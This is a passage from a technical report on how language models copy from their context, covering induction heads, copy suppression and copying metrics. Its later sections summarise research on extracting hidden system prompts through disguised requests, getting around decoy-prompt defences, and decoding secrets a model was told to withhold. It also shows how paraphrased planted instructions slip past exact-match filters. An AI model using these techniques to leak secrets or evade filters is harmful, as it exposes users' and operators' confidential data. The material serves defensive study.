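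The experiments on the two routes suggest that a model would depend on the token route to copy a random API key, because the key has no meaning. It could copy a familiar sentence or a common code pattern by either route, because these do have a meaning. This is an inference, as none of these studies tested real keys, planted instructions or insecure code.

The nonsense lists are the closest evidence for how models copy secret keys, because both consist of tokens with no meaning as a group. If models copy keys the same way, removing enough token heads should cause errors in the copied key. The model can't paraphrase a key like `T9xK4w`, and a key with even one wrong character is useless to a thief.

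Tests of larger models show that this kind of copying works better on random strings than on repetitive ones. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found that frontier models copy random letters almost perfectly but often stop too early or too late when copying long runs of the same letter. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, made 1,000-token strings by repeating a short block and then changing some tokens at random. The three frontier models they tested copied these strings less accurately when more of the repeated blocks were left intact. They also found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on many other repetitive strings that fitted easily into their contexts.

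We would expect both results if models find their place by matching the last few tokens, as an induction head does. In a repetitive string, those tokens appear in many places, but in a random key they usually appear in only one. The tests covered only the frontier models' outputs, so we don't know which heads did the copying.

The prediction is less reassuring for text that has a meaning. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction to forward a message to every contact. If one assistant paraphrases the instruction, the next assistant to read it can still carry it out. A function that pastes user input straight into a database query remains insecure when a model rewrites it the way Llama-3-8b rewrote the loop. A model asked to translate its hidden system prompt might reveal the contents without copying a single sentence. A filter that searches for exact matches could miss the copy in each of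 these cases.

Many secrets fall between these extremes. A password such as `BlueDolphin` is made of ordinary words, so a model might copy its meaning and write "blue dolphin", which is close enough for someone to guess the original. The variable name `max_retries` also has a clear meaning, but the program breaks if the assistant calls it `retry_limit` in one place. Weakening the token heads to protect the API key could therefore also make the model copy variable names incorrectly.

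One could test the prediction by putting a random key, a password made of words and a planted instruction in the same context, and removing token heads a few at a time. The key should fail first. If all three fail together, the two routes are less separate in that model than in Llama-2-7b, as they already seem to be in Pythia.

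## How models hold back a copy

A model that copied whenever it could would make obvious mistakes. After "All's fair in love and", the word "love" is a likely guess, because words that appear once in a text often appear again. The right word is "war". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, described an attention head in GPT-2 small that corrects errors like this one. They called its work *copy suppression* and divided it into three steps:

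1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that is already in the context. At "and", the residual stream comes to favour "love".
2. A later head builds its query from that prediction, so it attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head's output-value part lowers the logit of the token it has read. "Love" becomes less probable, and every other token, including "war", becomes more probable.

*All's Fair in Love and Love* (McDougall, Conmy and Rushing) reports that without head L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), GPT-2 small completes "All's fair in love and" with "love" instead of "war". The head finds the token in the context that the model is about to write and makes the model less likely to write it. It doesn't supply "war", so some other component must already favour that word. An induction head, by contrast, finds the token that followed the current one last time and copies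 it.

### The evidence from GPT-2

McDougall and colleagues first studied the head on ordinary web text. They took the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, which accounted for about half of its total benefit, and checked a sample for all three steps. The copied token had to be among the model's top ten guesses just before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered most. About 80% of the sample met all three criteria. In one example, the text read "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", and the head lowered the logit of a third "Adobe" where the next word was "passwords".

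They also worked out from the head's weights what it would do with each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit is among the ten that the head lowers most when it reads the token. For 95.7%, a query built from a prediction of the token matches that token better than any other. Many of the exceptions to the first result are words like "of" and "the", which models have little reason to copy from earlier text.

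The head often lowers the scores of related words as well. After "prisons", for example, it may lower the score of "prison" the most. So it holds back some copies that change a word's form, although most of the relations that McDougall and colleagues checked were close, such as plurals, capitalization and shared roots.

To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything it does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

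share explained = 1 − (change with only copy suppression left / change with the whole head removed)

The result was 76.9%, but it depends on the measure. This figure uses KL divergence, which compares whole probability distributions. When McDougall and colleagues used the absolute change in loss instead, the share was 45%. In a stricter test, they let only the predicted token direct the head's attention, and the share fell to 25%. It rose to 61% when they included related words and fitted an adjustment for each token. Something else in the stream evidently helps direct the head, and McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain precisely when it acts or how strongly.

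L10H7 also makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, while most heads make it more so. A model is overconfident if, for instance, the predictions to which it gives a probability of 70% come true less than 70% of the time. Reducing overconfidence may be why such heads form, or it may be a side effect of correcting naive copies. The correction isn't very precise. L10H7 helps on average, but it makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better.

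GPT-2 small has a second, weaker copy suppression head. McDougall and colleagues found heads with the same attention pattern in GPT-2 medium and weaker examples in the Pythia models, but they didn't work out the mechanism in those models. Olsson and colleagues had already seen heads in large models that find an earlier match, as induction heads do, but then lower the logit of the token that followed it. L10H7 also does this when a random sequence repeats, even though copying is correct in that case. It also lowers the logit of "Mary", the correct answer, in the sentence about Mary, John and the drink, but not by enough to change the model's answer.

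The head reacts to a predicted copy, so removing the heads that make the prediction also stops the suppression. McDougall and colleagues removed the three main name-mover heads from GPT-2 small and measured how much the later heads compensated. The two suppression heads accounted for 39% of the compensation because they no longer suppressed "Mary". Removing copying heads to prevent a leak may therefore give less protection than expected, even if no backup head starts copying.

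### Copying develops before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the same name task through the training of three Pythia models. They counted an answer as correct if the name mentioned once ("Mary") had a higher logit than the name mentioned twice ("John"), so a random guess would be right half the time. Early in training, all three models did much worse than that. The smallest model's accuracy fell to 32% at step 2,000 of 143,000 before recovering to nearly perfect. Accuracy also fell below chance in all nine additional training runs of a model that size, which used different random seeds, data orders or starting weights.

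The dip is only in the model's preference between the two names. At the lowest point of the dip, the smallest model's top prediction was neither name on almost 99% of the prompts. Its loss on ordinary text fell steadily throughout the dip, so a record of the overall loss would not have shown the dip.

Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the error to a group of attention heads that promote the repeated name. The smallest model had 21 such heads out of 144. They chose the heads using one set of prompts and tested them on prompts with different names and sentence patterns. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences in which no name repeats. This shifted the preference towards the right name in all three models.

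That result alone doesn't show that the heads copy a name, because they might raise the logit of any repeated name without carrying its identity. So Dahiya and Blondin replaced what the heads read at the first "John" with what they would have read if another name had been there, leaving the sentence, the second "John" and the heads' attention unchanged. In the smallest model, the logit of the original name fell by 2.0 and the logit of the substitute rose by 2.3. The larger models showed the same pattern with smaller changes. The heads were therefore carrying the particular name from the first mention to the output.

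The head that later does most to correct the error was almost inactive during the dip. In the smallest model, it gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end of training. Its direct effect on the logit of "John" went from almost zero to a large negative value over the same period.

Dahiya and Blondin then copied this one head's final weights into the early model and left everything else as it was:

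| Model | Accuracy at the lowest point | With the head's final weights | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32% | 69% | 35% |
| Pythia-410M | 29% | 89% | 68% |
| Pythia-1B | 36% | 81% | 41% |

The gap in the last column is the difference in how strongly the early and final models prefer the right name. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted eight randomly chosen heads instead, they closed at most 11% of the gap. The final models still answered 78% to 99% of the prompts correctly without the suppressing head, so it accounts for only part of the correction.

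Making the early head stronger did not work. Multiplying its output by 16 raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 32% to 36%. The early head doesn't yet attend to the repeated name, so this mostly amplifies irrelevant information.

Copying and suppression are therefore separate abilities, and a model can copy without being able to suppress copying. Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying comes first in ordinary training, but they reproduced the dip in tiny models that learned a common rule, "repeat the last symbol", and a rarer exception to it. All ten models fell below chance on the exceptions at first. This suggests that a model learns to hold back a copy only after it has seen enough cases where copying gives the wrong answer.

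Their head may also work differently from L10H7. It suppresses the wrong name, while L10H7 suppresses the right one, and Dahiya and Blondin didn't test whether it reacts to a predicted copy. It seems to react partly to the repetition itself. When they replaced the output of the first MLP with its output for a sentence without the repetition, the head's attention to the second "John" fell from 93% to 68%. "Copy suppression" may therefore cover several mechanisms with a similar effect. Two independently trained GPT-2 models followed the same order, with the later suppressing head doing almost nothing at first. The evidence for name copying, however, comes only from the three Pythia models.

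### Could a stronger brake protect a secret?

If models already contain heads that work against copying, strengthening those heads might stop the coding assistant from pasting the API key into its code. The closest experiments concern false statements. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". It then multiplied the attention that certain heads, including L10H7, pay to the false word.

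*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment. GPT-2 gave the true answer to only 412 of 10,000 such prompts. Multiplying the heads' attention to the false word by ten raised this to 5,274, but multiplying it by a hundred ruined the model's output, and only 70 answers were right. Strengthening random heads in the same layers tenfold made little difference, so the effect comes from these particular heads.

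But the heads' effect doesn't seem to depend on which answer is true. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer was already part of the subject's name, so the model could copy it from there. With the tenfold increase, GPT-2 was right on 71% of those prompts and 23% of the rest, where it often gave neither the true answer nor the false one. The stronger heads kept GPT-2 from copying the false answer, and in many cases it probably copied the true one from the subject's name instead.

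Campregher and colleagues then put the true answer in the first sentence, so that copying it was correct. The more they strengthened the heads, the less often the models repeated it. With the heads strengthened tenfold, both GPT-2 and the much larger Pythia-6.9B gave the right answer less than 70% of the time, and when Pythia failed, it mostly wrote "the" or "also". A coding assistant that suppressed copying like this would also get variable names wrong.

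L10H7 is particularly poorly suited to suppressing API keys. It helps when a predicted copy fits badly, as "love" does after "love and", but a key fits perfectly after `api_key =`. The head's response to repeated random sequences suggests that it would still push against the key, but it would do the same to any other exact copy.

Moderate suppression might not stop the assistant from copying the key. Suppose the key has 20 tokens and the assistant gives each correct token a probability of 0.99. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, it writes the whole key 82% of the time. If suppression lowers each probability to 0.9, this falls to 12%. But each correct token is still by far the most likely, so an assistant that always picks the most likely token would still write the key correctly. The same calculation applies to a 20-token line of code that the user wants to keep.

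The brake would be far more useful if it responded to an instruction such as "keep this key confidential". None of these studies tested such an instruction, and none of their results show the brake responding to one. The nearest evidence comes from Campregher and colleagues, who replaced "Redefine" with other openings, including "Repeat" and "Pretend the following is true". The important heads in GPT-2 still favoured the same answers, and their strength varied only a little. This is weak evidence about current assistants, because GPT-2 had no training in following instructions. (Researchers also use "suppression" for models' avoidance of a secret's digits, which is a different thing.)

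Some evidence suggests that copying could be suppressed more selectively. In Pythia-6.9B, some attention heads had large effects for one kind of answer and almost none for another. One favoured the copied answer when the answer was a place and the remembered one when it was a language. But distinguishing places from languages is very different from distinguishing secret from public text, because the same string might be a secret in one file and a harmless example in another.

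Someone could instead strengthen the suppression only at the position of the key, much as Ortu and colleagues did for the false word. The software would then have to locate the key first, and could just as well remove it before the model reads it. To find secrets by itself, a head would need a query that picks them out. The failed amplification in Pythia suggests that strengthening a head can't make up for a missing query. The model would have to learn such a query or a separate gate that controls copying.

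## Measuring copying and finding where it happens

Researchers have to measure copying to tell whether a change makes a model copy less. They can compare the model's output with its input, look at which tokens its attention heads attend to, or change a head and see how the output changes. These methods often give different results. A head can attend to the right token without affecting the output, and a model can copy well with few heads that look like induction heads.

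### Comparing the output with the input

The strictest measure is *exact match*, the share of strings that a model reproduces without an error. To measure it, Guo and colleagues told each model to output only the string between two markers. They tried 50 strings for each length, from 30 to 3,000 characters, and each degree of repetition. Before scoring the replies, they removed any reasoning, quotation marks and spaces. They counted empty replies as failures, which affects the results because Qwen3.5 returned 112 of them, all on repetitive strings. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) applies exact match to passages from contracts, scientific papers and code, as well as to random sequences. Models often drifted from the text partway through or failed to stop in the right place.

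*Edit similarity* gives partial credit:

edit similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to correct the copy / length of the longer string)

Suppose the assistant copies an API key of 40 letters and digits and gets one character wrong. The copy scores 0 on exact match and 97.5% on edit similarity. Exact match is the better measure for a user whose program needs the key, but it may not be for a security team. A thief who knew that one character was wrong would have only 2,440 keys to try (40 positions times 61 other characters), if the service allowed that many attempts.

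*N-gram overlap* measures copying as the share of runs of n consecutive tokens in the output that also occur in the input. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) reports it for the reasoning that seven models wrote on a long-context benchmark. With 8,000 tokens of context, the overlap for three-token runs ranged from 20.0% for Claude to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. With 64,000 tokens, Claude's overlap rose to 29.7%, and Qwen-3.5-Plus's rose from 41.5% to 70.8%. Some of the increase could be due to chance, because a longer input contains more short runs to match. But chance is unlikely to explain matches of ten tokens, and over half of the ten-token runs in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning also occurred in the 64,000-token input.

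Overlap is a poor measure of leaks. If a 500-token reply contains a 20-token key, the key accounts for less than 4% of the reply's three-token runs. A reply that repeats the user's question at length scores much higher but leaks nothing.

Researchers who can see a model's probabilities can also show it a random sequence twice and measure its loss on the second half. Because the sequence is random, the model can predict the second half only by copying from the first.

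### How small errors add up

The earlier calculation for a 20-token key works for a string of any length. If each token has probability p of being right, given that all the tokens before it were right, then for a string of n tokens:

probability of an exact copy = p^n

| Accuracy per token | A 30-token key survives | A 1,000-token file survives |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 37% |
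| 99% | 74% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 4% | Practically never |

A small change in per-token accuracy can therefore decide whether a copied string is usable, especially if the string is long. A drop from 99.9% to 99% would put an error in almost every long file that a user wants back unchanged, while a 30-token key would still be copied correctly three times out of four. Even at 90%, someone who could ask 50 times and try every answer would get the key about 89% of the time, if the attempts were independent.

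In tests by Wen and colleagues, every frontier model's exact-copy accuracy fell as the strings grew longer. The formula predicts this, although each token may also be harder to copy in a longer string.

Average token accuracy doesn't determine how many strings a model copies without error. If a model copies nine keys perfectly and gets every token of a tenth wrong, its average accuracy is 90%, and 90% of the keys are correct. The table gives 4% for the same accuracy because it assumes that all tokens are equally difficult. Anyone testing for leaks should therefore count whole strings.

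### The induction score

The usual attention measure is the *induction score*. Researchers show the model a sequence of N random tokens twice and record how much attention a head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define it as:

induction score = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ_i A_i,i−N+1, for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

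As before, A_ij is the attention from position i to position j. In the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, N is 5. At position 6, where A repeats, the formula uses the attention from position 6 to position 2, which holds B. A head would score 1 if it always put all its attention on the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

Researchers don't agree on how high a head must score to count as an induction head. Godey and Artzi count every head above 0.3. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, take the top 2% of heads in each model, regardless of score. A fixed threshold is sensitive to test length because attention spreads over more positions in longer text. Taking a top percentage always labels some heads as induction heads, even in a model that has no good ones.

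The scores also vary widely between studies. Godey and Artzi found 13 to 15 heads above 0.3 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, using sequences of 128 tokens. Bajaj and colleagues repeated sequences of 1,000 tokens in models with seven to nine billion parameters, and the *average* head scored between 0.26 and 0.54. With a threshold of 0.3, a large share of the heads in those models would count as induction heads. The two sets of figures seem unlikely to come from the same measurement, so it seems safer to use the scores only for ranking heads within one study.

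A head can score high without copying. L10H7 in GPT-2 small, for example, attends to the right match but lowers its logit. Name-mover heads can copy despite a low score because they need no earlier match. Godey and Artzi's models with a separate part for copying had only four heads above the threshold, yet copied repeated random sequences better than the ordinary models did.

Bajaj and colleagues found a similar mismatch in whole models. They showed each model 500 common words in random order, repeated the word from the middle of the list, and recorded the probability the model gave to the word that had followed it. Gemma-2-9b gave that word a probability of 7%. Llama-3.1-8B gave it 0.1%, less than the 0.2% expected from guessing evenly among the 500 words, even though its heads had an average induction score of 0.34. Yet Llama can copy lists almost perfectly when the prompt contains examples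 of a list followed by its copy. One repeated word may be too little evidence that the rest of the list is about to repeat.

### Testing what a head writes

Olsson and colleagues checked what an attention head writes by giving models random tokens and calculating what share of the head's total increase in those tokens' logits went to the token it was attending to.

The eigenvalue test, which Elhage and colleagues used to count copying heads, needs only the weights. Ferrando and colleagues write out its table of each token's effect on every logit as:

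M = W_E W_V W_O W_U

W_E turns a token into the vector that enters the residual stream, and W_U turns the stream into logits. An eigenvector of M is a combination of tokens that M only rescales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor, which is positive if the combination raises its own logits. Olsson and colleagues summarized the eigenvalues in a single number between −1 and 1:

eigenvalue score = Σ λ / Σ |λ|

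A score of 1 looks like clear evidence of copying, but it isn't. Consider a vocabulary with only two tokens, A and B, and a head with these effects:

| | Change in A's logit | Change in B's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Head reads A | −1 | +3 |
| Head reads B | −2 | +4 |

The eigenvalues of this table are 1 and 2, so the head scores 1. But the head promotes B whichever token it reads, and reading A makes A less likely. The test can't detect this because the eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal, here −1 + 4. The score therefore shows only whether tokens raise their own logits on average.

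The test also can't distinguish exact copying from looser kinds. If a head raises "she" and "her" equally when it attends to either word, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0 and the score is again 1, even though the head preserves gender but not the exact word. Because the test ignores attention, a head could also get a perfect score without ever attending to the API key.

In small models without MLPs, the eigenvalue score agreed well with the copying score that Olsson and colleagues measured on random tokens. They relied on the random-token score for larger models, where MLPs make the weights much harder to interpret. Before a head in a deep model reads a position, other components have added to the residual stream there, so the head's input may no longer resemble the raw token vectors in W_E.

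### Removing heads, and what removal can hide

Ablation and activation patching test whether a head causes copying. The token and concept copying scores of Feucht and colleagues are patching measures of this kind. Since other components can hide the effect of an ablation, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much they hide. They compared two quantities: a head's *direct effect*, which is what it adds to the right token's logit, and the actual change in that logit when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. Any difference comes from the rest of the model:

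self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the ablation measures less than half of the head's contribution.

Some of this repair requires no backup head. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, and the other components' outputs affect the logits more. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for about 30% of self-repair. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model predicted the right token better without the head. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes cases where removing a whole attention layer caused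 another layer to compensate for part of the loss.

The way a head is removed also affects the result. In most of their reported ablations, Olsson and colleagues set a head's output to zero but kept all later attention patterns as they were in the intact model. This isolates the information that the head passes on for later heads to copy. It should also make a previous-token head look almost useless to the induction circuit, because that head's role is to determine where the induction head attends.

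A head's importance also depends on the task. Yin and Steinhardt removed high-scoring induction heads from 12 models but kept the function vector heads, which carry information about the task. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy on tasks learned from ten examples no more than removing random heads did. But induction heads mattered more than function vector heads for how much prediction improved between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, at least in models with more than 345 million parameters. Neither experiment directly measured how well the models could repeat a key.

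Attention patterns can mislead in translation models too. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers removed the 48 heads of a six-layer translation model one at a time. Some heads with readable patterns were dispensable, while some with confusing patterns were critical.

### Do only a few heads copy?

Some ablations suggest that a few heads account for most of a model's ability to recognize patterns in its context. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B ten examples and asked it to separate strings with a pattern, such as XHXH, from strings without one. Removing the highest-scoring induction head made little difference, but removing three or more of the model's 1,024 heads cut the share of patterned letter strings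 it recognized by about 75 percentage points.

However, this task requires a model to recognize a pattern, not reproduce text. On letter strings *without* a pattern, the model did better after losing three heads, so it may partly have shifted towards answering "no pattern". Doan and colleagues also saw broken outputs after the ablations. The decline was more gradual in Qwen2.5-7B.

Bajaj and colleagues tested copying more directly. Their prompts contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy the last list. They measured the probability that a model followed each letter it recalled with the right next one:

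| Heads removed | Llama, induction heads | Llama, random heads | Qwen, induction heads | Qwen, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The models are the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The results for 50 heads are strong evidence that induction heads matter for copying. Removing 100 random heads did about as much damage as removing 100 induction heads, so that comparison provides little evidence about induction heads in particular. Fifty heads is also more than a handful, though only about 5% of Llama's total.

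In the test with 500 words, Bajaj and colleagues also removed induction heads from only the upper or only the lower half of the layers. Either way, the probability of the right word fell less than when they removed the same number of heads from the whole network. They conclude that the circuit is spread across the model's layers.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives more evidence that copying isn't confined to a handful of heads. It measures how much better models predict a block of random tokens the second time the block appears, and how much of that gain disappears when the five heads that attend most strongly to the right match are removed. Removing them eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain, depending on the model. The loss was smallest in GPT-2 large and nearly as small in GPT-2 medium, where the rest of the model made up for almost all of the removed heads'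 contribution. Removing much larger groups of heads doesn't settle the question. In Pythia-2.8B, the group with the most induction heads contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, and removing a comparison group that shared half its heads with that group destroyed 90.5% of the gain.

Where copying happens may differ between model families. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) examines how small models copy a number from their written reasoning into the final answer of an arithmetic problem. In Llama, the heads that mattered were in layers 10 to 15. In Gemma, setting one head's output to zero lowered accuracy by 19.4 points, but when the researchers replaced outputs with their averages instead, the heads mattered mainly as a group. Qwen's accuracy fell sharply only after about 14 heads were removed.

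In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) scored all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters, separately on matching and copying. Doan and colleagues cite the study as evidence that copying ability is spread across nearly all heads. They describe an experiment in which heads were removed in order of copying score, lowest first, and the total copying score fell almost linearly from the start.

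Bansal and colleagues removed heads in order of their importance for 14 language tasks, starting with the least important. The total copying score fell quickly and steadily, which shows that even heads with little importance for those tasks can raise the logit of a token they read. Most of the heads with high copying scores were in the upper layers. The total matching score, by contrast, fell sharply only after they had removed 40% of the heads. They conclude that only a small set of heads can do both matching and copying.

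Separating finding a token from writing it resolves much of the disagreement. Many heads can write whatever they read, but far fewer find the right place to read. This would explain why removing the heads that match best does so much damage in some models, and why others recover. A replacement head only needs to attend to the right token, since it can probably write it already. Chen and colleagues saw signs of the same flexibility during training, when the role of induction head seemed to move from one head to another. In the coding assistant, a researcher may be able to find the heads that currently copy a key, but has to check whether other heads copy it after those are removed.

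### What an outsider can measure

All the attention and ablation measures require access to a model's weights. With that access, a researcher can show that a particular set of heads causes copying in one model on a given kind of prompt. The evidence is strongest if removing those heads does more damage than removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ from one another, so the result may not hold for a closed model such as Claude.

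An outsider can still measure a closed model's output. Guo and colleagues, Wen and colleagues and *Copy Less, Ground More* all measured output without looking inside the models. The test of swapping one random key for another also needs only the output. But if the key doesn't appear, testers can't tell from the output whether the model failed to find it, withheld it, or wrote it and a filter removed it. Exact-match tests also usually tell the model to copy, so they measure its ability to copy. To estimate how often a model leaks a key unasked, testers need ordinary requests that give it no reason to print one.

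Tests for leaks also need many conversations. If a model leaks a key in one conversation out of 1,000, a test with 50 conversations will miss the leak 95% of the time. A test needs about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the leak at least once.

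## Secrets in the context

The API key in the coding assistant's context can get out in several ways. The assistant may copy it word for word into a reply or a file. It may give an answer that doesn't contain the key but depends on it closely enough for someone to work the key out. Or other software may save or publish the key without the model copying anything. (Keys that a model memorized in training are a separate problem.)

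### Hidden prompts repeated word for word

Companies often adapt a model to a task by putting a hidden prompt before the user's messages. Competitors may try to get the model to repeat it. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) seems to give the first account of what happens inside a model when it repeats a hidden prompt.

They collected 961 prompts: 243 instructions for standard language tasks, 233 leaked prompts from custom versions of ChatGPT, 153 role-play prompts and 332 API descriptions, which list the commands that a software service accepts. They asked models for these prompts, either openly or in ways that disguised the purpose, and calculated the *uncovered rate*:

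uncovered rate = prompts the model gave away / prompts tested

The loosest criterion for counting a prompt as leaked requires the output to contain three consecutive tokens from it, while the strictest requires a perfect similarity score.

In the Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the leak rate rose with size. Llama-2-7B leaked long prompts in full less often than short ones, as we would expect if small errors add up. But longer prompts contain more fragments that can leak. When prompts averaged 663 tokens, the leak rate for runs of 12 tokens was close to 100%.

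Among prompts of 256 to 1,024 tokens, models leaked some API descriptions in full but almost no prose prompts. This surprised Liang and colleagues, because models generally leaked familiar text more readily, and API descriptions are full of unfamiliar strings such as web addresses and generated keys. The reason may be that exact copying works best on strings that a model can't paraphrase and that have only one match in the context.

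The chat version of Llama-2-7B output 2% of prompts in full when asked for them openly and 37% when the request was disguised.

The results for GPT-4 are harder to interpret. An early version got a perfect similarity score on 79% of prompts when asked openly, but the rate for runs of 12 tokens was only 3%. A complete copy of a long prompt would contain many such runs, so most of the 79% can't be complete copies. The similarity score divides by the length of the shorter text, so a short reply that matches only part of the prompt may get a perfect score. Liang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tended to rephrase prompts.

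### What the diagonal line shows

When a model repeats its prompt, some attention heads link each token of the reply to a matching place in the prompt. On a plot of the attention weights, these links form a straight diagonal line. Liang and colleagues call this "parallel translation", where "translation" means moving a token unchanged from one place to another. They measured it in two ways:

α_cur = [Π_t A(g_t, p_t)]^(1/N)

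α_pre = [Π_t A(g_t, p_t−1)]^(1/N)

Here p_t is the t-th of the prompt's N tokens, g_t is its copy in the reply, and A(g, p) is a head's attention from g to p. Both measures are geometric means, so one very small value lowers the whole score.

In the three successful extractions examined, eight to ten attention heads had unusually high α_cur. These were mostly the same heads each time, and all were in layers after the third. The three failed extractions showed no such pattern.

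The indexing suggests that induction heads didn't produce the line, although it looks like their work. If the prompt contains the key `T9`, `xK`, `4w` and the model has just copied `xK`, the next token to write is `4w`.

| Token the head reads in the prompt | Measure that detects it | Kind of pattern |
|---|---|---|
| `T9` | α_pre | One token before the match |
| `xK` | α_cur | The same token |
| `4w` | Neither | Induction |

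An induction head would attend to `4w`, the token after the match. The heads with high α_cur attend to `xK`, which the model has already written. If they promoted that token, the model would write `xK` again.

They could still help indirectly by passing the position of `xK` to an induction head, as in the "pointer arithmetic" circuit. However, that circuit may not work in many later models.

The same line could also be an induction pattern, if Liang and colleagues labelled each step by the token the model was about to write rather than the one it had just read. In their appendix, they calculate attention from the internal vectors of the two tokens themselves, which is evidence against this. A shift of one position would be hard to see on a plot of a long prompt. Testing the same heads on a repeated random sequence would settle the question.

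Six cases are also very few. A more basic problem with the comparison is that the failed replies had nothing in common with the prompt, so they contained no copy for a head to link to its source. The line may therefore show only what attention looks like while a model copies. Liang and colleagues suggest pruning the eight to ten heads, but they didn't try it, and backup heads might take over the copying.

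### Decoys and other defences

Liang and colleagues did test several changes to the prompt itself. The table gives the share of prompts that still got a perfect similarity score:

| Change to the prompt | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 31% |
| A request not to disclose it | 29% | 20% |
| Random symbols inserted | 14% | 22% |
| Rewording meant to be less predictable | 59% | 34% |
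| An instruction to quote no more than 20 words | 24% | 15% |
| Repeated nonsense before the prompt | 6% | 26% |
| A fake prompt before the real one | 9% | 9% |

The fake prompt worked best across the two models. On GPT-3.5 it cut the rate from 31% to 9%, the 71% reduction that Liang and colleagues report. The diagonal line now connected the reply to the fake prompt, so the model was still copying, but from a harmless source.

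Rewording made leaks worse, perhaps because a language model had written the new versions, which made them easier for it to predict. The repeated nonsense protected Llama-2 well but gave GPT-3.5 little protection.

Liang and colleagues report that these defences reduce performance only slightly, which is true of most of their tests. But on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 65.5% with the fake prompt. They also didn't test requests designed to get around the fake prompt. Someone who knew about it could ask for the text after it.

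### Recovering a secret the model never states

A model can refuse every request for a secret and still give it away. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight proprietary models a random number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then gave them ordinary tasks, such as listing random numbers, and a small second model, the decoder, tried to work out the secret from the answers. The decoder had been trained on answers that the model being tested gave while holding other secrets, which the researchers had chosen.

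The decoder identified two-digit secrets correctly every time for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it recovered the whole number in 82% of cases for Opus and 44% for Gemini, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more. Decoders trained on shuffled secrets lost almost all of the advantage over random guessing, so the training procedure didn't produce the result.

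These are best cases, because the researchers report the task and the number of answers that worked best for each model. The preparation was also expensive. Training the four-digit decoder for Opus took 200,000 queries and cost about $5,000, although an attacker would pay this only once to target every user of the model.

### How avoiding a number can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues propose that the models leak because they avoid the number they are protecting. They call this *suppression* and measure it as:

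suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the secret / how often it would by chance)

Each two-digit number should make up 1% of a random list. Claude Opus 4.6 had a suppression of 0.63, so it wrote the protected number about 0.37% of the time.

Suppose a model picks at random from the hundred two-digit numbers, 00 to 99, but never writes the secret one. After it has listed a thousand numbers, the chance that any given other number is still missing is about 0.99^1000, or 0.004%, so the one missing number is almost certainly the secret. Real models write some numbers more often than others even without a secret, so the decoder first has to learn what each model's lists normally look like.

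Avoiding one exact number can't explain the four-digit results, because a list of a hundred four-digit numbers leaves out about 99% of the possibilities anyway. The secret must affect the list more broadly, for example by making its first digit less common. If first digits were evenly spread, a given digit would have only about a 0.003% chance of being missing from a hundred numbers. This fits the finding that first digits were the easiest to recover. The broader effect may also explain why recovering the digits one at a time, with each question building on the last guess, raised the success rate for Opus from 44% to 82%, although the same method did worse than the simpler one on Gemini.

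Other results also support the suppression account. When the context held other numbers of the same length, the decoder recovered only the protected number better than chance. Models that suppressed more also tended to leak more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But the correlation mostly reflects the difference between models that leak and models that don't. The order among the leakiest models is unclear. Opus, for example, suppressed less than GPT-5.4 but leaked more.

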